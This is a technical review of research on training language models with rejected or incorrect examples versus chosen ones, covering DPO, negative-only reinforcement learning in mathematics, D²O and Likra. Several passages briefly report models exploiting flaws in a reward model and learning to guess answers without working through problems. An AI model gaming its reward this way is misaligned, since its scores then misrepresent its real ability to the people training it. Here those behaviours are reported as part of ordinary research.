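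### Why a fixed dataset is different

The identity needs samples from the policy, because each response's probability has to cancel the one in the denominator. In a fixed dataset, responses appear with frequencies D(y | x) that have nothing to do with the current policy, and the average becomes

$$\sum_y D(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is the SFT direction for the whole dataset, and it is zero only when further SFT on that data would not change the model. Adding a constant to every reward now also trains the model to imitate every response in the data, including the bad ones, and subtracting a constant also trains it to avoid every response, including the good ones.

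With one chosen and one rejected response from the example, the average change to the logits is (0.3, 0.2, −0.4, −0.1). Rewards of +1 and −1, shifted by a constant k, give the update

$$(k+1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+(k-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

Setting k to 1 gives SFT on the chosen response, setting it to −1 gives the downward push alone, and setting it to 0 gives DPO's direction. These are the three updates in the table, apart from a factor of two in step size for SFT and the downward push. On fixed data they produce different results. SFT makes the chosen response the most likely of the four, while the downward push leaves the other plausible response most likely.

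At the start of training, DPO falls between the two cases. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both responses in each pair and the policy starts as a copy of that model, so at the first step the pairs are samples from the current policy. Across all the pairs the model could generate, the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses sum to zero on average, so raising chosen responses and lowering rejected ones have the same expected effect. With a real dataset the two effects are only approximately equal, because there is usually only one pair for each prompt, and the equivalence ends as soon as the policy changes.

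Often the responses don't come from the model being trained, even at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue data came from an unidentified language model, and they first fine-tuned their model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to that data. With pairs like these, removing the downward push on rejected responses changes the expected update from the first step, so an experiment can measure its contribution.

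## Can a model improve from negative examples alone?

In mathematics it can, provided the model already solves many of the problems. Zhu and colleagues showed this in June 2025 by splitting reinforcement learning into two halves and training a model on each. Their verifiable reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so the loss for a prompt is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{+} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{-} = \sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

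Training on L₊ raises the probability of correct answers, and training on L₋ lowers the probability of incorrect ones. In both cases, the model samples its own answers and an automatic check marks each as correct or incorrect. The negative-only run discards every correct answer, so no update directly raises the probability of a correct answer.

Zhu and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised for mathematics. They trained it on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight sampled answers per problem. They also ran PPO and GRPO on the same problems.

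### Accuracy in one attempt and in 256

They scored the models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they drew n answers to each problem, counted the correct ones, c, and averaged the following quantity over the problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@k is 1 minus the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent.

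Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, and a second model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With eight attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.6 per cent of the problems and the second still solves 50 per cent.

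The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, on the MATH test set and two competition sets.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
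| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

On MATH, negative-only training produced 93 per cent of PPO's gain in pass@1 (accuracy with one attempt), and positive-only training produced 81 per cent. These percentages add up to far more than 100, so neither measures how much of PPO's gain comes from that type of example. On the two competition sets, positive-only training had the highest pass@1 of all the methods.

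With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer MATH problems after positive-only training than before, and exactly as many after negative-only training. The apparent rise on AIME 2025 is weak evidence, because that set has only 30 problems and the rise over the untrained model is two problems. On the larger MATH set, negative-only training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

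Results were similar for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering or answer more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, about the same as GRPO's 93.9 and close to the 94.5 that the model already reached in its reasoning mode. Positive-only training did not improve the direct mode. The model clearly had the ability before training, and penalties were enough to elicit it.

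Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the model's prior, the probabilities it learned before this training. As in the earlier four-response example, lowering the probability of a wrong answer mostly raises the probability of whatever was already likely, so a correct continuation gains if it was already plausible. They add that the reduction is small for tokens with a probability near 1, so the ordinary grammar inside a wrong answer is preserved, and that the updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

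This explains how penalties can help, but only part of it explains why they preserved more variety than rewards did. Near-certain tokens are equally protected in positive-only training, because the same factor multiplies the upward push. The two methods differ on problems the model has mastered, where positive-only training keeps updating the model after negative-only training has stopped.

### What the gap between the two runs can mean

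The positive and negative halves have the same expected gradient, by the baseline identity, when the samples come from the current policy. The 5.7-point gap at 256 attempts on MATH must therefore come from how each run estimates and applies the gradient.

Sampling noise is one likely cause. Suppose a model has two correct ways of solving a problem, uses each half of the time, and never gets it wrong. Negative-only training leaves this model unchanged. Positive-only training samples one of the solutions and raises its probability, to 73 per cent with the step size used in the earlier example, so the other falls to 27 per cent. The two possible updates cancel on average, but a training run applies only one of them, so the model ends up using one solution more often even though both are equally correct.

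Clipping and the reuse of each batch for several updates also break the identity, and so add to the difference.

The negative-only run may also have changed the model less, because fewer answers are wrong as accuracy rises, which leaves less to train on. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions, stayed near its original level under negative-only training and fell sharply under positive-only training. But a model that has changed less will keep more of its original variety, and the experiment did not match the runs on distance from the starting model. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is also confounded, because those two used a KL penalty and the one-sided runs did not.

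Zhu and colleagues trained on both correct and incorrect answers but gave the correct ones only a tenth of the weight. With fresh samples, this weighting leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. The combined method matched PPO's 76.6 per cent on MATH with one attempt and reached 96.7 per cent with 256. It also stayed stable in long training, whereas the performance of negative-only training began to decline after hundreds of updates. Giving positive examples a small weight therefore helped even in the setting where negatives did best.

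The gap in pass@256 matters to anyone who can check many attempts and keep a correct one. But it is not evidence that wrong answers contain information that right answers lack, because the automatic check supplies the same information to both runs.

### The same model with opposite results

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also found that training on incorrect answers alone could rival standard training. They used two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned long step-by-step reasoning through SFT. They ran GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics questions, calculated the advantages as usual, then removed either the correct or the incorrect answers before each update.

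For the smaller model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 28.8 per cent to 35.0 with negatives only, 34.0 with positives only and 36.4 with both. On four tests unlike the training data, negatives only did best, averaging 46.1 per cent, compared with 44.1 for positives only and 44.9 for both. When Mu and colleagues added distracting material to the prompts, the corresponding averages were 45.4 for negatives only, 39.7 for positives only and 42.4 for both.

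They then trained the smaller model for longer, in three stages with rising limits on answer length. Training on negatives alone in all three stages scored 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, against 40.5 for standard training, but averaged higher over ten tests (49.0 against 47.5). The best average, 49.6, came from using negatives alone in the first two stages and both positives and negatives in the last.

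However, Mu and colleagues' procedure gives the two runs different expected updates, unlike the simple ±1 reward. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, then in a large group the two runs multiply that question's expected gradient by

$$\text{positive only: }\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \text{negative only: }\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

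leaving aside GRPO's averaging over tokens. On a question that the model gets right nine times in ten, negative-only training has a factor of 3 and positive-only training a factor of one third. On a question that it gets right one time in ten, the factors swap. Negative-only training therefore concentrates on questions that the model can mostly answer, and positive-only training on those that it mostly can't. The better scores on unfamiliar tests could come from this choice of questions as well as from the kind of example.

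The 7-billion-parameter model is a less clear test because standard training, which uses both positive and negative examples, didn't raise its AIME 2024 score either. The score fell from 55.3 per cent to 54.4 with standard training, 54.9 with negative examples alone and 49.2 with positive examples alone. On the four less familiar tests, standard and negative-only training each raised the average from 59.8 to 64.7.

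In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used the same 7-billion-parameter model and reached a different conclusion. Training on only positive or only negative answers damaged the model's reasoning, and the damage grew as training went on. Training on negatives alone still gave better validation scores than training on positives alone, but the model improved steadily only when trained on both.

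Training length may explain part of this disagreement. Mu and colleagues stopped when performance levelled off, while Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps. Tang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty and split each batch into 16 smaller ones, so most updates used answers from an outdated policy. Given the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw in long negative-only runs, short and long tests of the same method could easily give different results.

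Tang and colleagues' other two models show that the results depend heavily on the starting model. On a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' main test, negatives alone improved the reward, though less than positives and negatives together. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further tuning, the reward fluctuated without lasting improvement, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated penalties, which keep moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become common. When trained on positives alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working through the problem, although its reward later recovered.

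They also tried different weightings of positive and negative advantages on the mathematics model. Validation scores were best when negative advantages had twice their usual weight relative to positive ones. This supports giving negatives more weight, but not leaving out the positives.

### Human rejections without human-chosen responses

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Negating Negatives* that rejected responses could be the more reliable half of safety data, even though rejection only means that a response was judged worse than another. In the datasets they examined, chosen responses were often only slightly less harmful than rejected ones, and some were toxic. Training a model to imitate such responses can reinforce the harm that the training was meant to remove.

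Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), keeps the responses that people rejected and replaces the chosen ones with responses from the model itself. It resembles DPO, but it averages over K generated responses y₁ to y_K:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\big[\hat r(x,y_1)+\dots+\hat r(x,y_K)\big]-\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\hat r(x,y^-)\Big).$$

Here r̂ is DPO's implicit reward, which includes the factor β, and α/β sets the relative weight of the rejected response. The full method allows a different reference model in each term, but the main experiments used the original model for both. Averaging limits the damage if one generated response is harmful. Duan and colleagues also added instructions, including moral ones, when they sampled from the model, to get better responses at the start.

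D²O therefore needs no positive labels from people, but it still raises the probability of the generated responses relative to the rejected one. The moral instructions influence which responses are generated.

The main tests used Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023, and about 14,000 safety prompts. The table reports harmfulness and helpfulness scores from separate reward models, and how often GPT-4 judged each trained model's response better than Alpaca's.

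| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O without generated responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D²O without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D²O reduced harmfulness far more than DPO did on human pairs. It also beat the score of −3.16 from a DPO run on the full safety dataset. This gain did not require human-chosen responses.

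The bottom two rows show the effect of removing or changing the replacement responses. Without any generated responses, the method only trained the model to make rejected responses less likely, and it kept about 40 per cent of its reduction in harmfulness. With responses generated without special instructions, it kept only 5 per cent. Alpaca's ordinary responses were poor substitutes for good ones, and training against rejected responses could not make up for that.

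Helpfulness fell below Alpaca's original score in every version. Duan and colleagues got better helpfulness results with another model, Phi-3-mini, after using GPT-4o to help select better generated responses. Helpfulness rose from −2.2 to 0.8 while harmfulness barely changed, from −15.1 to −15.4, so good positive examples mattered much more for helpfulness than for harm.

### What kept negative-only training stable

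Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, developed a method that works with accepted responses, rejected responses or any mixture, with no need for pairs. Its target is the set of good responses that the reference model already produces. Since the chance that a response is good is one minus the chance that it is bad, the same target can be written using rejected responses alone. The policy then maximises

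$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The first term lowers the probability of rejected responses. The KL term penalises the policy for assigning low probability to responses that the reference model often produces, so it works like imitation of the reference model.

A simple case shows why negative-only training can work. Suppose people reject half of the reference model's responses. Apart from a constant, the KL term rewards a high log probability for all of the reference model's responses, both rejected and accepted. When β is 2, as in most of the negative-only runs, the upward push on rejected responses exactly cancels the downward push in expectation, leaving only the upward push on accepted responses. Negative-only training is then equivalent to SFT on the good responses, obtained by subtracting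 the bad ones from everything the reference model writes.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2B, a small language model from 2024, could improve from negative examples alone. For each prompt, the model generated four responses, a reward model ranked them, and the bottom two counted as rejected. Training on only the rejected responses raised the reward if the KL term was strong enough. They reported that its weight, β, had to exceed 1 and that training was unstable at lower values. Training on only the accepted responses was stable at any β, and training on both kinds was faster than training on either alone.

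This test removed chosen responses only from the last stage, and the reward model had still learned from human comparisons that contained them. The run with both positive and negative examples learned faster, but it was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its results on an independent comparison by GPT-4 fell partway through training.

Negatives contributed more to the method's results in a robotics experiment on stacking objects. Training on accepted actions alone earned an average reward of 27, and imitating all the recorded data earned 24. Combining imitation with rejected actions earned 77, and adding accepted actions raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had built the dataset to make the effect strong, with many bad episodes and few labelled good ones. Negatives are most valuable in cases like this, where a model must imitate a mix of good and bad data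 and the labels show which parts to drop.

### Cheng's case for prohibitions

Cheng's March 2026 position paper builds a general argument from results like these. A person judging which of two responses is better has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and usefulness together, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. Cheng argues that no finite number of comparisons can capture this, so models learn surface signs of quality, such as agreement with the user.

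On this view, errors are easier to specify because a response either has a given fault, such as contradicting itself or containing instructions for making malware, or it doesn't. Cheng holds that prohibitions on such errors are finite, can each be checked separately, and accumulate without conflict, since each new one rules out some responses and never readmits one that an earlier prohibition excluded. After enough prohibitions, anything a fluent model still produces should be roughly acceptable, and negative feedback would then suffice for much of alignment.

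Cheng offers no experiments, so the argument depends on other people's methods, most of which train on more than negative examples. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, and training then favours the better responses. D²O lost most of its effect without its generated responses. Cheng also cites negative-only unlearning, but its purpose is to make a model forget material. The clearest support comes from Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where an automatic check compares responses with a known correct answer.

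The premise that prohibitions are finite is also doubtful. "Do not state falsehoods" is one rule, but it covers an unlimited number of statements, and a person or program still has to recognise each false one. Some prohibitions depend on context as much as preferences do. For example, instructions for opening a lock may be harmless if given to a locksmith but harmful if given to a burglar. A model that refuses every request would also satisfy a long list of prohibitions, so responses that satisfy them may be safe but useless.

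Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone "are inherently positive and may resist negative specification". Cheng would keep preference learning for those qualities and use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. Duan and colleagues' results with Phi-3-mini fit that division, since better positive examples improved helpfulness and hardly affected harm.

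The concession matters for RLHF because people's preferences between responses reflect helpfulness and tone as well as errors. Even if Cheng is right about safety and accuracy, negative examples would explain only some of the gains. Cheng also proposes a different kind of label, in which annotators state what is wrong with a response. In an ordinary preference pair, the rejected response may contain no error.

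### What the starting model must already be able to do

Much like Zhu and colleagues, Cheng explains the mathematics results by arguing that as errors become less likely, probability shifts to better answers the model could already produce. This can only work if those answers were reasonably likely to begin with.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested that condition on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, with DAPO as the standard method. For the one-sided runs, they left out either the correct or the incorrect answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

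| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Both kinds | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Negative only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Positive only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |

Training on negative examples alone recovered most of standard training's gain on mathematics but none of it on the puzzles. The puzzles were learnable, since standard training worked well on them and training on positive examples alone recovered more than half of that gain.

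This is probably because almost every answer to a puzzle was wrong at the start. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer then mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers. In the earlier four-response example, the rare response likewise gained nothing when the update pushed down the rejected one. A rare success is much more informative because it identifies an answer worth repeating.

The training method probably widened the gap. DAPO, like GRPO, scales advantages within each group of answers. For a question that a model gets right once in 16 attempts, the factor given above for positive-only training is 15 times the one for negative-only training. This scaling may therefore explain some of the failure of negative-only training, and a run with a plain reward of −1 for every wrong answer could do somewhat better.

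Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when pass@k shows that the model is already good at the task. But they class Llama as weak at mathematics, and negative-only training still improved its score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 from standard training. Llama solved about a third of the MATH500 problems before training, which suggests that negative-only training can work on a task the model isn't good at, as long as it regularly produces correct answers.

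For problems with checkable answers, the starting model must already answer correctly often enough that making errors less likely makes correct answers more likely. In these experiments, a starting rate of about 1 per cent correct was too low and about 33 per cent was enough, but the tasks differed and the results do not show where between these rates the threshold lies. The model must also already write coherently, because it cannot learn to do so from penalties, and too many penalties can destroy this ability, as happened with Qwen3-8B-Base.

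Learning human preferences from negative examples likewise requires a model that can already write responses people would accept. Alpaca could write such responses to safety prompts, but its ordinary samples were not good enough. D²O worked well only when Duan and colleagues added instructions to get better ones.

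## Does the lesson lie in the rejected response or in the chosen one?

When training on preference pairs improves a model, the model may have learned by imitating the chosen response or by avoiding the rejected one. It may also have learned from the difference between the two. The result that most supports learning from rejected responses comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers can train on right and wrong answers separately.

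### A separate model of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, took Mistral-7B, a base model from 2023, and trained two adapters for it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. One adapter trained on questions paired with right answers, and the other on the same questions paired with wrong answers. Both used the ordinary SFT loss, so each adapter made its own kind of answer more likely. The combined system, which they named Likra, scores an answer a to a question q by subtraction:

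$$s(q,a)=\log p_{+}(a\mid q)-\log p_{-}(a\mid q).$$

Here p₊ is the probability under the adapter for right answers, and p₋ is the probability under the adapter for wrong answers. Likra picks the option with the highest score.

The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound; the right answer is table salt, and a wrong option is salt water. The second test, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

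| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the gain on ARC-Challenge came suddenly, between 64 and 128 wrong answers. That step took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Right answers were hardly needed, because the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the adapter for right answers with the untouched base model.

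They argue that a few dozen wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so the base model must already have had the knowledge. But it also gave high probability to plausible wrong answers, and training on right answers barely changed that. The adapter fine-tuned only on wrong answers did separate right answers from wrong ones, making wrong answers to test questions more likely and right answers less likely.

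However, the adapter may have learned the style of wrong options. The wrong options in the training and test data come from the same source, so any habits of length or phrasing would help the adapter spot them without knowing any science. HellaSwag is especially open to this problem, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. Hamdan and Yuret did not test this explanation, which would require testing the adapter on wrong options from a different source.

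Habits of phrasing cannot explain the whole gain. In another run, the wrong answers to the science questions were HellaSwag endings such as "is playing the piano", and accuracy still reached about 70 per cent. The gain over training on right answers alone was roughly a quarter of the gain from using the real wrong options. Unrelated answers probably still help because an adapter trained on them learns to ignore the question. Its probabilities then mostly reflect how common a phrase is in general, and subtracting them removes the base model's bias towards common phrases.

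Likra also differs from RLHF in that it doesn't generate text and only compares the options it is given. Its training uses no negative gradient either, since both adapters learn by imitation and the minus sign appears only when Likra scores an answer. Likra is therefore closer to a reward model than to a policy. Its results are good evidence that wrong answers help a model judge answers, but much weaker evidence that they help it write better ones.

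### Plausible mistakes and obvious ones

Wrong options from the same question helped Likra more than answers taken from other science questions or from HellaSwag. Hamdan and Yuret connect this to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning, which stressed the value of near misses. A near miss differs from a correct example in only a few ways, so the learner can tell which difference matters. "Salt water" and "table salt" differ in their chemistry, whereas "is playing the piano" has almost nothing in common with "table salt".

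In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to DPO in mathematics, where the model does generate its answers. They first trained a separate model to make convincing mistakes. Its reward was highest for a wrong final answer, with bonuses for reasoning that a reward model and an AI judge rated as sound, and a one-point penalty for bad formatting. They then used this model's solutions as the rejected responses and the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones.

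Each target model had already been trained with GRPO. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on seven benchmarks before and after DPO with two kinds of rejected response. One kind, ordinary mistakes, came from sampling solutions and keeping those with wrong answers.

| Model | After GRPO | DPO with ordinary mistakes | DPO with plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
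| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are higher than those reported by Di and colleagues, who divided the sum of seven scores by eight. They claim an average improvement of 2.03 per cent in their abstract, but the gains over GRPO calculated from the individual scores are only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter model also got worse on three of the seven benchmarks. Plausible mistakes therefore did little to improve models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

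The harm from ordinary mistakes is more striking. The chosen responses were correct solutions in both DPO runs, yet the 3-billion-parameter model's scores differed by five points depending on the rejected ones. The two kinds of mistake also came from different models, so they differed in more than plausibility. But a third set of mistakes, from a model trained with an AI judge's quality ratings, also left all three target models below their GRPO scores, so using another model's mistakes was not enough to help.

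In a further test, Di and colleagues stopped requiring the mistake-making model to give wrong answers, so some "rejected" solutions could be correct. Training the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against these solutions lowered its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0 per cent. With the requirement in place, training raised the average to 34.5 per cent.

### Wrong answers worth imitating

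A response with a wrong final answer can also be a good example to copy. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and made two training sets with the same 19,000 prompts, one containing only solutions with correct final answers and the other only solutions with incorrect ones. They then ran SFT on the base version of Qwen2.5-14B with each set separately.

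| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Base model trained on incorrect solutions | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Base model trained on correct solutions | 52.8 | 39.4 |

SFT on incorrect solutions improved on the instruct version's scores by about three quarters as much as SFT on correct ones did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to useful steps inside the incorrect solutions, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. The final answer is a tiny part of a long solution, and SFT trains the model on the rest too.

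The result depends on which model wrote the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 was far better at mathematics than the model that copied it, so even its failed solutions showed better methods than that model already had. In other experiments, Yang and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it on its own responses to 2,069 questions. Imitating only its correct responses lowered its average on four mathematics and coding benchmarks from 66.1 to 64.6 per cent. Using a policy-gradient method that also penalised the incorrect responses instead raised the average from 66.1 to 67.4 per cent.

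Halving the penalty on the correct steps inside incorrect responses raised the average slightly further, to 68.5. Those steps are hard to identify reliably. An AI judge classed 55 per cent of the text in incorrect responses as part of correct steps, a model trained to assess reasoning steps classed 32 per cent that way, and the two agreed on only 22 per cent. Yang and colleagues reduced the penalty only where both agreed.

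An incorrect response can therefore contain both material worth copying and material to avoid, and how much of each depends on the model being trained. Likewise, a rejected response in preference data may still be better than anything the model would have written.

### The case for the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen response matters most. They start from a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses in the data and π_l that of rejected ones. If each pair combines independent draws from the two, the best policy is

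$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio in brackets compares a model of good responses with a model of bad ones, as Likra's score does. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected.

Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the rejected distribution π_l cancels π_ref, and the trained policy equals π_w, the distribution of chosen responses. They add that making bad responses even worse should matter little, because it changes the ratio π_w/π_l mainly for responses that are already rare among the chosen ones.

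The formula does not impose this limit in general. Suppose a policy writes good responses 80 per cent of the time, while 60 per cent of the chosen responses and 40 per cent of the rejected ones are good. Imitating the chosen responses would eventually lower the policy to 60 per cent. With β at 1, the formula raises the odds of a good response from 4 to 4 × (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 9, or a probability of 90 per cent. Smaller values of β move the policy further, and Pan and colleagues note that typical values are between 0.03 and 0.1. If the rejected responses were also 60 per cent good, the policy would stay at 80 per cent.

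DPO may face a different limit when the data contains no good responses. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not change the probability of responses missing from the data, but their proof assumes that each response is independent of the others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with one preference pair, in which a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the data. So DPO can make a language model more likely to give good responses that it never saw in training.

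Pan and colleagues also study a version of DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They prove that with a small β, this is close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. A small β gives every pair almost the same weight, so by the earlier identity for fresh samples, the downward pushes on the policy's own samples cancel out. In experiments, this version scored within two points of SFT on all five benchmarks, for both datasets they tried.

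The responses that come from outside the policy provide the direction for training, so chosen responses are not inherently more informative than rejected ones. If the policy generated the chosen responses and the rejected ones were fixed, the upward pushes on the chosen responses would cancel out, and training would mostly move the policy away from the rejected responses.

### Changing one side at a time

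Pan and colleagues' main experiments compare the chosen and rejected responses more directly. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with SFT but no preference training, and collected five responses to each prompt, which a reward model ranked. The table gives results with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of another model, with a correction for length. The other tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

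| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second best over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| DPO, second worst over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| SFT on the best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

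On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response clearly had a larger effect than the quality of the rejected one. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from second worst to best added 10.7 points. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from second best to worst added only 2.9 points. SFT on the best responses, which uses no rejected responses, achieved 97 per cent of the gain from DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses.

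The other tests support this conclusion less. SFT on the best responses did not improve MMLU or IFEval, but DPO with the same responses chosen over the worst ones improved both by about three points. The training settings for SFT and DPO may account for some of that difference. Comparing two DPO runs avoids this problem. Training with the second-best response chosen over the worst gave better results than training with the best chosen over the second best on every test except AlpacaEval 2. On the other four, a wider gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses more than made up for a poorer chosen response. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, training with the better chosen response gave higher scores on all but one test.

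Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the quality gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the effect of quality from the effect of the gap. When they raised the quality of both responses and kept the gap about the same, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the same chosen responses and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones, scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. For each point on the reward model's scale, raising the quality of both responses improved scores at least two and a half times as much as widening the gap.

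### Two weak responses and a better student

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) began with a result that seems to contradict this. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, because it learned to imitate weaker models. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 64.5.

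Their hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when both responses are worse than its own. They illustrated this with an easily counted quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
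| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |

No response in this DPO data had more than three headings, yet the trained model made almost every word a heading. It had learned from the difference between the responses that more headings are better, and nothing in the pairs limited how many. Contrast between responses therefore gives the model a direction to move in, without the target that imitation provides. When that direction is general quality, the model can improve beyond both examples, but the same mechanism can also exaggerate a minor stylistic difference to an absurd degree.

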